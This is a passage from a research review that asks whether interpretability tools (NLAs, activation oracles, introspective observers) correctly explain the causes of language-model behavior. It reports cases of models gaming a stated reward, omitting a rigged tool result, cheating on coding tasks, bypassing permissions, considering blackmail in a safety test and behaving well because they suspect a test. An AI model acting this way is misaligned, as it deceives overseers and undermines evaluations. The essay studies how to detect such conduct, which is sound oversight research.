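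The NLA could also suggest a false cause. Gemma once filled in a Twitch channel name, "xqc", that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA explanations described generating examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. With these explanations, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without them, it had leaned towards the right answer.

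Karvonen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the missing links. One is that the activations don't contain them, in which case researchers would have to examine the model's weights or circuits. Another is that the activations do contain them but the tools fail to extract them. The first seems plausible for at least some behaviors, because an activation comes from the original run, whereas the effect of an edit depends on how that run differs from one that never happened. Gemma could represent both parameter names and the wrong range without representing that different names would have led it to the right range.

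Some behaviors may involve little processing that a tool could detect. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose from 14 television shows and write a story, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show came first in the list, but in only 4 when it came last. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity as the reason. A reader of the forum version of the study suggested that the model had learned from its training data that lists of shows tend to start with the best one. If so, position could affect the choice without the model representing it as a reason.

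### Would the tools do better in an audit?

All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, in which an investigator looks for a secret or habit that researchers have fine-tuned into a model. In those games, as with the secret-word models, a tool can succeed by reporting something that isn't in the prompt. When a behavior arises naturally, its cause is often a visible feature of the prompt. Reporting that feature adds little unless the explanation also identifies it as a cause.

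In their summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues give reasons why the result may not apply to the audits in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Most of the behaviors CHIVE found are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, whereas a model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. Auditors can also focus on the most specific and surprising explanations, which may be more informative than the average one. And they often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Detecting such a belief could be useful even if nobody can design a prompt edit to test its effect.

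In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version, one of the researchers says he expects the tools to be most useful where testing inputs and outputs is hardest, such as when a model's answer has flaws that the model detects but that are too subtle for people to notice. CHIVE can't include such cases because all its labels come from prompt edits that someone was able to make. He still considers it a fair test, one where he thought the tools might help, and he lowered his opinion of them when they did not.

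Distinguishing what a model believes from what causes its behavior also helps auditors less than it seems to. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a model's view that a bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refrained. An auditor who is reassured by the explanation is therefore relying on a counterfactual claim, the kind of claim that the tools did not help to judge. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on tool outputs should count only as suggestive evidence. This is reasonable even if the tools work better on complex behaviors, because no one has measured how much better. Most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so they can't show how much the tools contributed.

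Others defend the tools as a source of hypotheses for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defense using four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to find a cause. In one, a model had ignored a wrong result from a calculator because it had already worked out the answer itself. Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without mentioning the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. In the calculator case, both models listed the published cause first in all ten attempts. Across the four cases, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. But if a model can usually list the right hypothesis without a tool, the harder task is to work out which one is right, and the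 tools did not help with that.

### Training explainers on the results of interventions

NLA training does not reward causal claims for being correct. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead train models on the results of interventions, so the training penalizes wrong causal claims.

One of their tasks uses activation patching. The researchers give the target model the text "Paris is the capital of" but replace its activations at "Paris" with those from "Rome is the capital of". They do this for a quarter of the layers at a time and record whether the next word changes from "France" to "Italy". They then train a second model, the explainer, to predict whether the output changes, and to what, from the original text, a description of the patch and the inserted activation. In another task, the target answers a multiple-choice question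 that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B", and they train the explainer to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

The table shows how often each explainer got the whole answer right, including the new output, when Qwen3-8B was the target:

| Explainer | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

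Training therefore made a large difference. In only 8.6% of cases did untrained Qwen say that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it did in about half. But each explainer was tested on the same kind of intervention it was trained on, and the question always specified the intervention. The tests therefore don't show whether an explainer that can predict the effect of removing "Hint: B" would also identify the hint in a long prompt as the part that affected the answer.

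The explainers generalized more widely in a third task, where they learned to describe the texts that activate a given component of a sparse autoencoder. An explainer trained only on these components also described whole activations better than the baselines did. Li and colleagues scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict where a direction would be active, with 100 meaning a perfect correlation. On whole activations, the trained explainer scored 50, untrained SelfIE scored 43, and copying the description of the most similar training example scored 39. However, these descriptions cover what a direction encodes but not how the model uses it.

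Karvonen and colleagues used the CHIVE data for a broader test of training on causes. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model saw one of its own responses and answered yes or no to a claim that a certain edit would change its behavior. On new investigations, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training. This held even for transcripts from an automated red-teaming tool that had supplied no training data. The larger Qwen had produced the data by investigating its own behavior, so it could not have been learning from a more capable investigator.

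On the unfiltered set of claims, both trained models slightly outperformed Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, and the gains came mostly from behaviors with vague causes. It is therefore possible to predict these behaviors better than Opus did without running the edit.

### From natural behaviors to planted hints

The researchers also tested the trained models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Some prompts described a personal conflict and added the user's opinion of who was at fault. Others were multiple-choice questions with a cue, such as a professor's opinion. In every case, the model had given the answer that the hint favored. Removing the hint would have changed the answer in half the cases and made little or no difference in the other half. A generic explanation such as "the model agrees with the user" was equally true of both halves, so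 it could not separate them.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model said that removing the hint would change the answer. A good predictor has a high first number and a low second one:

| Target and predictor | User's opinion: hint mattered / did not | Multiple-choice cue: hint mattered / did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82 / 9 | 83 / 53 |
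| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67 / 12 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0 / 0 | 19 / 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11 / 0 | 45 / 1 |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32 / 3 | 62 / 3 |

The small model initially answered yes to everything, but later distinguished most of the cases that involved a user's opinion. It did less well on the multiple-choice questions. Opus had an advantage there because it could often identify the correct answers, and answers that would have stayed the same without the cue were more likely to be correct.

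The results were much weaker when the question did not mention the hint. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write out the causes of their behavior, and then asked them why they had given an answer. For the personal conflicts, the trained Qwen3-8B gave the user's opinion as the cause in 84% of cases where it had changed the answer and 82% of cases where it had not. The larger model did better, with 61% and 31%. When Opus was asked why the target had answered as it did, it gave the user's opinion every time, whether or not the opinion had changed the answer, so its explanation was generic in the strict sense.

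The written explanations also did poorly on counterfactual simulatability, which measures how well an explanation helps predict the effects of edits. They helped weaker models make these predictions but made the strongest models less accurate. The trained models predicted which specific edits would change their own behavior, and many of these predictions were wrong. Training thus improved their ability to judge a proposed cause more than their ability to find one.

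### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Li and colleagues found that Qwen explained Qwen better than Llama did, although both had trained on the same data. They attribute this partly to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals in a way that another model cannot. If they are right, a model might be able to report causes that an outside reader of the transcript would miss.

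In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that the advantage "follows from the architecture". An activation from Qwen is already in the form that Qwen's layers process, whereas Llama first has to learn to translate it. A model could therefore be better at reading its own activations without any special ability to observe itself.

Some results from Li and colleagues support the objection. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, described the components of Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did much worse, scoring 13 on whole activations, but its score rose to 34 after the researchers trained a mapping between the two models' activations. Similar activations seem to matter more than being the same model.

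The objection applies less directly to the hint task, where the explainer receives only text and so has no foreign activation to translate. Yet Qwen's lead over Llama was larger there than in the patching task. In discussing earlier work, Singh and colleagues suggest a different explanation for this kind of success, which is that a model may simulate its response to the altered prompt and then report the result. They accept that this is privileged access, but argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states as states, which simulation does not require.

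This second requirement matters less to someone who wants to know what caused an output, because a prediction that comes from simulation can be just as accurate about the effect of removing a hint. The requirement matters more when a model reports on a state that nobody can check by editing the prompt. Earlier work on one such kind of report had found that models can sometimes detect when researchers inject a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too, and failed to tell the two cases apart even when given a separate option for prompt manipulation. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

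Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the best-controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices, such as between apartments, using randomly assigned weights for five attributes. The weights never appeared in the training data. The model's reports of how much each attribute counted correlated at 0.54 with the weights that actually drove its choices, and training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning could not guess the weights. The fine-tuned model did report something causal about itself, but it was a stable preference, not the reason for one particular answer. It could also have learned the weights as facts about itself during fine-tuning, without observing how it made each choice.

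Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged access with the CHIVE data and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on 23,944 claims about its own behavior and, separately, on the same number about the other's. After training, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The researchers suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that a model may first need to learn the target's general habits, which takes more data when the behaviors are this varied.

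A later study, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), found a large advantage for an "observer" role added to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about what the model has done or would do in its usual role as an assistant. It shares the assistant's weights and has its full context, while a typical verbalizer receives a few activations from one layer. The observer's training included counterfactual questions made with the CHIVE method. On five tests, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, its mean AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.828 for an outside model that read only the transcript. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647.

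The gap between the observer and the two larger models is hard to interpret. The larger models both scored well below the outside model that had no training on Qwen, so they may have been poor at the task for reasons unrelated to access. The study used only one target and did not test whether the other models could oversee themselves better. The researchers acknowledge that the observer may have learned to model the assistant's behavior without reading its internal states.

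The counterfactual questions also contributed little to the score of 0.907. The observer had already reached 0.904 after the first stage of training, which used only questions about the assistant's likely behavior and about hidden instructions it had followed. The second stage, which included the counterfactual questions, taught the observer to reason before answering. When it reasoned first, its score rose from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as an outside model that reasoned over the transcript. All these scores are for yes/no judgments about a behavior named in the question. The researchers did not evaluate the observer's open-ended answers, the type of answer that gave models trained on CHIVE data the most trouble.

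## Has intervening on the described state confirmed the description?

The tools in the CHIVE test could read the target model's activations but not change them. Changing them is a more direct check, because if an explanation correctly describes what a state does, altering the state should alter the output in the way the explanation implies. Researchers tried this on English explanations of a language model in 2023, three years before NLAs, and the explanations did badly.

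### Labels for single neurons

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, so its activation is one number, not a vector. Typical explanations were "days of the week" and "color-related words". The researchers scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to simulate the neuron's activity.

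Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 explanations from the best-rated 0.6%, first by observation alone. If the explanation "days of the week" is right, the neuron should be active on the names of days and on nothing else. That neuron was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples of their supposed concept (precision), and 50% of the text that activated them was an example of that concept (recall).

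These explanations scored high because the scoring used only ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is half wrong, but it will probably get a perfect score because "2001" rarely appears in five random excerpts.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the output. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024. The experimenter records a neuron's value while the model reads "The year after 2000 is", then runs the first prompt again with that value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year to the answer, the model should now write 2001. In symbols, for a base prompt b and a source prompt s, the test requires that

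output(b, with the neuron's value taken from s) = output(s).

This is a demanding standard, because the swap has to produce one particular answer. A neuron whose replacement merely garbles the output fails.

The tasks included converting units, comparing years, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals. The researchers ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped increasing shares of the top-ranked neurons, starting with 1%, 6% and 12%. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping randomly chosen neurons. The explanations beat random selection only for numbers, where they still did much worse than a simple ranking by how closely each neuron's activity followed the concept.

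The success of that simple ranking shows that some of the model's neurons carried the concepts, so good explanations could have passed. However, the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. Part of the failure may therefore come from explaining neurons one at a time. NLAs avoid this difficulty because they explain the whole vector at a token. Their reconstructor can also turn an edited explanation into a new vector.

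### Steering with an edited explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor to test explanations as follows:

1. Copy the activation h at one token and have the verbalizer explain it.
2. Edit the words that describe the state of interest and leave the rest of the explanation alone.
3. Run the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, which gives the vectors ĥ_orig and ĥ_edit.
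4. Subtract to get Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig. Whatever the two texts share, including any confabulations, should largely cancel.
5. Rescale Δ, add it to the activation at the same token and layer, and let the model continue.

The last step replaces h with

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

Because of the rescaling, the added vector can be much longer than the difference between the two reconstructions. For example, if a small edit turns the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees without changing its length, the difference is about 3% of that length, and a strength of 0.5 would enlarge the difference about 18 times. An edit that changes many words, like those to Claude's explanations, would probably turn the reconstruction further and need less enlarging. Still, a successful result shows the effect of a large change in the edit's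 direction, which may differ from the effect of the edit at its natural size.

### From rabbit to mouse

The first experiment used the couplet about the carrot. The researchers edited the explanation at the line break, changing every "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". In one steered completion, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced its "starving rabbit" with "a ferocious mouse".

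At strengths of 0.5 and above, no completion ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. Fewer than 80% of completions ended in either word, because many partly broke down, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers put the overall success rate at about 50%, which may count only the cleaner completions.

The result shows that adding a vector at the line break can change how the next line ends, and that the change matches the edit. It is weaker evidence that the explanation had found a plan. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the steered model wasn't carrying out a different plan for a rhyming couplet. The vector may simply have made those words more likely in any text, a possibility Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. One way to test this would be to add the vector at the end of a line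 of prose, where there is no rhyme to plan.

The researchers also tried a stricter intervention, which they call direct patching. It replaces the activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited explanation, scaled to the original length. This removes the original activation and doesn't enlarge the edit. Direct patching had no effect on what Opus 4.6 wrote. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

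The researchers suggest that in Opus, the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or reconstruction may preserve it poorly. In the first two cases, the explanation could be right that the activation encodes "rabbit" even though the ending does not depend on that activation. The Haiku result is better evidence that an explanation described a state the model used. But the researchers already knew from separate work which layer to read, and an auditor investigating a new behavior usually would not have that information.

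### From rewarded to penalized

In the second experiment, the edit did not name the output. Opus 4.6's system prompt contained a one-line reward function that assigned a reward of 0.2 to even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. Opus always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

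According to the NLA explanations, the model knew that even numbers were rewarded, suspected an alignment test, and was weighing odd and even answers but had not settled on either. The edit tested only the first of these claims. The researchers took five explanations of the activation at the closing bracket of the tag around the reward function, changed mentions of reward to penalty, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at that bracket only. They repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations and compared the results with steering by a random vector.

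The edited vector increased the share of odd answers more than the random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plot these shares against steering strength, with shading for the standard error of the mean. If each point is based on ten completions, as the procedure suggests, a share of 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The curves are therefore better evidence that the edit had an effect than of its size.

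Small changes to the prompt also affected whether Opus gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface. But Opus gave even numbers more often when the researchers increased the reward stated in the prompt. This is evidence, independent of the NLA, that the reward influenced the choice.

### A belief, or an added instruction?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the reward experiment as an improvement on the rhyme experiment. The edited text about the couplet contained "mouse", the word the model then wrote. The edit to the reward explanations only changed a reward into a penalty, and the model switched from even numbers to odd ones. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief "upstream of its choice of which number to output".

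Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which adding the vector may work much like inserting a sentence about a penalty for even numbers into the prompt. In that case, the experiment shows that the state is causally connected to the choice but not what kind of state it is. It could be a belief, a representation of the task instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, because the same steering would push any of these in the same direction.

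An even simpler possible explanation is that the odd numbers returned because steering removed the information about the reward. Since Δ is a difference, adding it removes "rewarded" as well as adding "penalized", and Opus gives odd numbers when it has no reward function. The random vector does not rule this out, because it does not target that information. A better control would be to ask the steered model for any integer, odd or even. If it had only lost the information, it should answer as it does without a reward function, but if it treated even numbers as penalized, it should mostly avoid them.

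To decide between the two published readings, researchers would need to know what the original activation was doing before anyone added a vector. They could test this by patching, which doesn't rely on an explanation of the activation. They would run the same request with a reward function that rewards odd numbers, copy the activation at the closing bracket, and insert it into the original run. If Opus then switched to odd numbers, its choice must have depended on the information about the reward in that activation. If it kept giving even numbers while the vector from the edited explanation still worked, the weaker reading would be more likely, because the vector would be acting as a new instruction rather than changing information the model was already using there.

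Even if the patch succeeded, the state might only be a disposition to write even numbers. The researchers could check this by asking the patched model a different question, such as which of two proposed answers would earn more. The patch should affect this judgment if the state represents the reward, but not if it is only a disposition to write even numbers. A belief about the reward would be harder to distinguish from a representation of the instruction that states it, since both should affect the judgment.

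### Editing a prediction of doubt

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran a similar experiment with more controls, testing whether edited explanations could make a reasoning model stop to check its work more or less often. Vitenko trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B. The NLA's explanations end with a paragraph predicting the text that comes next. The doubt edit replaced this paragraph with a prediction of "Wait, let me double-check that," and the continue edit replaced it with a prediction that the solution would go on to its next step.

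Vitenko added each vector once, at a single paragraph break, at a strength of 0.25. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with a marker of doubt, such as "Wait" or "Hmm":

| Paragraph break | No vector | Random vector, same length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

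The effects matched the meaning of the edits. Only the doubt edit made doubt more common, and only the continue edit made it much less common where the model was about to doubt. This is better evidence than a comparison with a random vector alone, because both edits came from the same procedure. But the doubt edit contains the word "Wait", which the measure counts, so this test has the same weakness as the one with "mouse".

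Other results suggest that the continue edit did more than suppress certain words. Vitenko averaged the edit's vectors over 35 paragraph breaks from one solution and added the average repeatedly while the model worked on new problems. On a standard 1,319-question test of grade-school mathematics, solutions became 45.8% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. In a smaller test, a direction computed directly from activations, without an NLA, removed about as many paragraphs of doubt as the continue edit but shortened the typical reasoning by only 27%, compared with 55% for the edit.

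The doubt edit, averaged in the same way, had no clear effect on the number of doubt paragraphs at any of three strengths, whereas reversing the continue vector nearly doubled that number at the lowest strength. Vitenko suggests that the doubt edit failed because all 35 breaks came just before the model expressed doubt, so the activations may already have contained what the edit was meant to add. If so, the failure doesn't count against the explanation.

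Vitenko's experiment lacked an important control because it did not test whether the reconstructor could produce an equally good vector from two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing, without any explanation of an activation. If it could, successful steering would show that the reconstructor can turn English into useful vectors, but would not be evidence that the verbalizer had described the activation correctly.

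Vitenko's measurements give some reason to expect this. Directions built from different solutions and paragraph breaks were almost identical, with cosine similarities from 0.93 to 0.999. Directions built from five paraphrases of the inserted text were less alike, with an average similarity of 0.754. The vector depended more on how Vitenko worded the edit than on which activations the verbalizer had explained. But the activations were already similar, because Vitenko chose paragraph breaks where doubt came next.

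Steering also didn't distinguish useful doubts from redundant ones. A doubt is useful if checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, and redundant if the answer was already right and stays so. A linear probe on the activation just before the check could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.75, but the steering vectors built from them pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99). The interventions support the generic description "the model is about to doubt", but they do not show that an explanation identified what the model was right to doubt in a particular solution.

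### The ignored tool result

In two other cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations without steering. The first came from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 and did not mention the tool's result, although its system prompt told it to report results accurately.

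The NLA explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on this stored answer. To check, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal component of a model contributed to an output. Components for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still reading the problem. When Opus wrote its answer, it drew on both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

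This confirmed the main points of a fairly specific causal explanation without relying on the verbalizer. However, the graph only estimates influence. Šekrst and Geld point out that the graph in the Dallas example was a hypothesis about the path from input to output until Lindsey and colleagues tested it by swapping Texas for California. An equivalent test here would suppress the components for "ends with 91" and check whether Opus then reported 492. The hypothesis was also easy to reach without an NLA. Karvonen and colleagues found that two other Claude models guessed it first every time.

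The graph did not test what the explanations implied about honesty. The explanations mentioned deception and awareness of an incorrect result only at the token where Opus gave its answer. From this, the researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. This reading is reasonable, but Sood's audit found that explanations can omit information that an activation contains, so the absence of earlier mentions is weak evidence that there was no such plan.

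### The unexpected Russian reply

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, a user writing in English mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA explanations had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, which suggested that the word wasn't the cause. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Opus still answered in Russian.

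They then examined five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Since these mentions often came before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while the responses remained in the original language. They later found examples of this.

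The explanations led to the discovery of faulty training data, which reading one conversation might not have suggested. The champagne edit showed that the word "vodka" was not necessary for the Russian reply. The faulty data are a likely origin of the behavior, and retraining the model without those examples would show whether they were responsible. Neither finding came from intervening on the activations that the NLA had described, so those activations may have encoded Russian without contributing to the reply.

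The checks also did not confirm the explanations' suggestion that Opus took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers counted references to each language, which does not show whether Opus had drawn a conclusion about the user or was preparing to write in Russian. Training on the faulty data could have taught the model to infer a user's native language, or simply to recognize English that reads like a translation and reply in the original language.

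*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes interventions that could test whether such a state affects the reply. The researchers take a direction in the activations that separates one language from another, then either push activations along it or remove their component along it. They also add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, to check that any effect comes from the direction and not just from disturbing the model.

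The most informative test for the Russian conversation would be to remove the component for Russian at the early tokens where the explanations mentioned it. If the reply then came in English, while an equally large random change left it in Russian, the reply must have depended on that component. Testing the claim about the user would require a separate direction for the user's native language, which could be derived, for example, from conversations in which Russian speakers ask for answers in English. If removing that direction changed the language of the reply, it would support the explanation that Opus was responding to its inference about who the user was.

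## Can explanations establish that a model suspects a test or hides an aim?

When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the error was obvious, and researchers could edit the prompt to learn more. But a model that suspects a test may behave well and not mention the suspicion in its text, and nobody can observe the suspicion itself.

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and it never questioned in its written reasoning whether the situation was real. But the NLA explanations of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Opus did suspect a test, its restraint is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real engineer. How much weaker depends on whether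 Opus would have acted differently without the suspicion.

Anthropic's researchers advise treating NLA explanations as hypotheses and checking them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is "sound exactly where it is least needed". Researchers can use an attribution graph to check an explanation of an ignored tool result. But they have no record of what a model believed about a test, and they know a model's hidden aim only if someone planted it.

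### Measuring suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make Opus 4.6 more or less likely to believe it was being tested, then checked whether its NLA explanations mentioned tests more or less often.

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and applied the NLA to each. A grader model judged whether each explanation showed awareness of an evaluation, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one explanation did. A separate grader checked the model's own text for awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the first grader on 97% of them.

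Their first manipulation compared sixteen evaluations with real use. NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test in its text. These are some of the rates that they and Anthropic reported:

| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
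| Internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

A transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 explanations is flagged, so these rates are sensitive to small grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations at random, it would count 78% of transcripts as aware. The low rates for real use show that false flags are far rarer than 3% on ordinary text, but they don't establish how often false flags occur on text that resembles a test. A rate of 26% could also come from very few flagged explanations, about one in 170 if flags fell at random.

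For the second manipulation, the researchers made steering vectors from two matched prompts, one containing a statement that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations, adding the vectors raised NLA-measured awareness and subtracting them lowered it, even on benchmarks such as MMLU, where Opus never wrote about a test. The researchers also reanalysed transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6, in which auditors had subtracted the vectors at increasing strengths on nine evaluations. On six of these, Opus showed almost no awareness to begin with. On the other three, both NLA-measured and written awareness fell steadily as the strength increased.

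In the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. NLA-measured awareness was lower or unchanged on all eleven. Several of the differences were within noise, partly because measured awareness was already low on some evaluations.

The blackmail test was an exception to the general pattern, because the NLA detected less awareness there than the text showed. It was also the only evaluation where Opus expressed suspicion in writing in more than 5% of transcripts. One reason the NLA detected less is that Opus expressed the suspicion in a short passage of a response several thousand tokens long, which a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss. But even the explanations of tokens right next to that passage did not mention the suspicion. Explanations that don't mention suspicion are therefore poor evidence that a model took a scenario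 to be real.

### A test, or text that looks like one?

The researchers found the grader hard to design because it had to distinguish explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. Here are some of its decisions:

| Evaluation | Counted as awareness | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | "this is a safety evaluation context" | An account of an AI assistant from 2024 considering its tools and data |
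| SWE-bench | "Consistent with swebench task format" | "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" |
| GPQA, a set of difficult science questions | "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" | "Indian chemistry exam format (likely ICSE/JEE 2023)" |

The first phrase in the middle column describes the situation as a test. The other two name the type of task, and would be just as accurate if a student had pasted a GPQA question into a chat for help. The 97% agreement shows that the researchers and the grader classified the wording consistently, but not that the model believed it was being tested.

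The label "GPQA-style question" has the same problem as "the model is refusing". It fits nearly every GPQA transcript, so it doesn't show whether Opus thought it was being tested in a particular one. The NLA may also use such labels because the instructions for its warm-start summaries suggested mentioning "domain/genre signals", and because the verbalizer, a copy of Opus, may recognize a well-known benchmark by itself. The two Claude Code transcripts that the grader flagged were both conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations may only have described the topic.

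Šekrst and Geld argue that all three manipulations leave this problem unsolved. A state that encoded artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would also be more active in evaluations than in real use, and it would respond to steering and realistic rewriting in the same way as a state that encoded suspicion of a test. For example, one original GPQA question was to identify an unknown compound, with four lettered options. The rewritten version begins, "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab", and omits the letters. If the NLA stops mentioning GPQA, Opus may have stopped suspecting a test, or the text may no longer look like GPQA.

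Steering is harder to explain this way, because the vectors came from a statement about testing, not from a change of format. But the researchers added them at every layer, including the one whose activations the NLA explains, so the NLA could have raised the score just by describing the added vectors, much as an activation oracle detected an injected pirate vector. Subtracting the vectors is more informative, because the mentions that disappeared had come from Opus's own processing. Those mentions seem to depend on something similar to what a statement about testing produces. It could be a belief about the current conversation, or an association with tests that any exam-like text would evoke.

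The study can show which of two evaluations, or which version of one, produces more of these mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure for such comparisons and note that a rate of 20% does not mean that 20% of the time the model believes it is in a test. A team that wants to make its tests more realistic can use the comparison even if the state is only a reaction to artificial text. But to learn whether good behavior in the blackmail test would carry over to real use, the team would also have to find out whether the behavior changes when the state does.

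### Asking the model instead

Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation would take less compute, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the model might work out the answer only when asked, and that a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to draw new conclusions because it receives only one activation. They also speculate that it may report honestly even when the target would not, because training rewards it for describing the activation fully. Šekrst and Geld reply that even a full description of a state can be wrong about what the state does. They compare this to psychology experiments in which people sincerely gave incorrect reasons for their own choices.

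Evidence suggests that NLAs can bring out information that a model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, wording the questions in 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations from the text than when it read the text itself. This supports using NLAs alongside direct questions. But the researchers already knew the answers, which were all facts about an author, whereas no one can look up whether a model suspected a test.

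*Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, a June 2026 blog post by Bai, compared direct questions, an activation oracle and an NLA on the same prompts. The prompts given to the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, included 200 from each of three benchmarks. When asked directly, the model often indicated that it was being evaluated, while the oracle and the NLA indicated this less than 5% of the time. The released oracle for Qwen3-8B indicated awareness of evaluation more often than the model itself did, but the one for Gemma 2 9B did so less often than its model.

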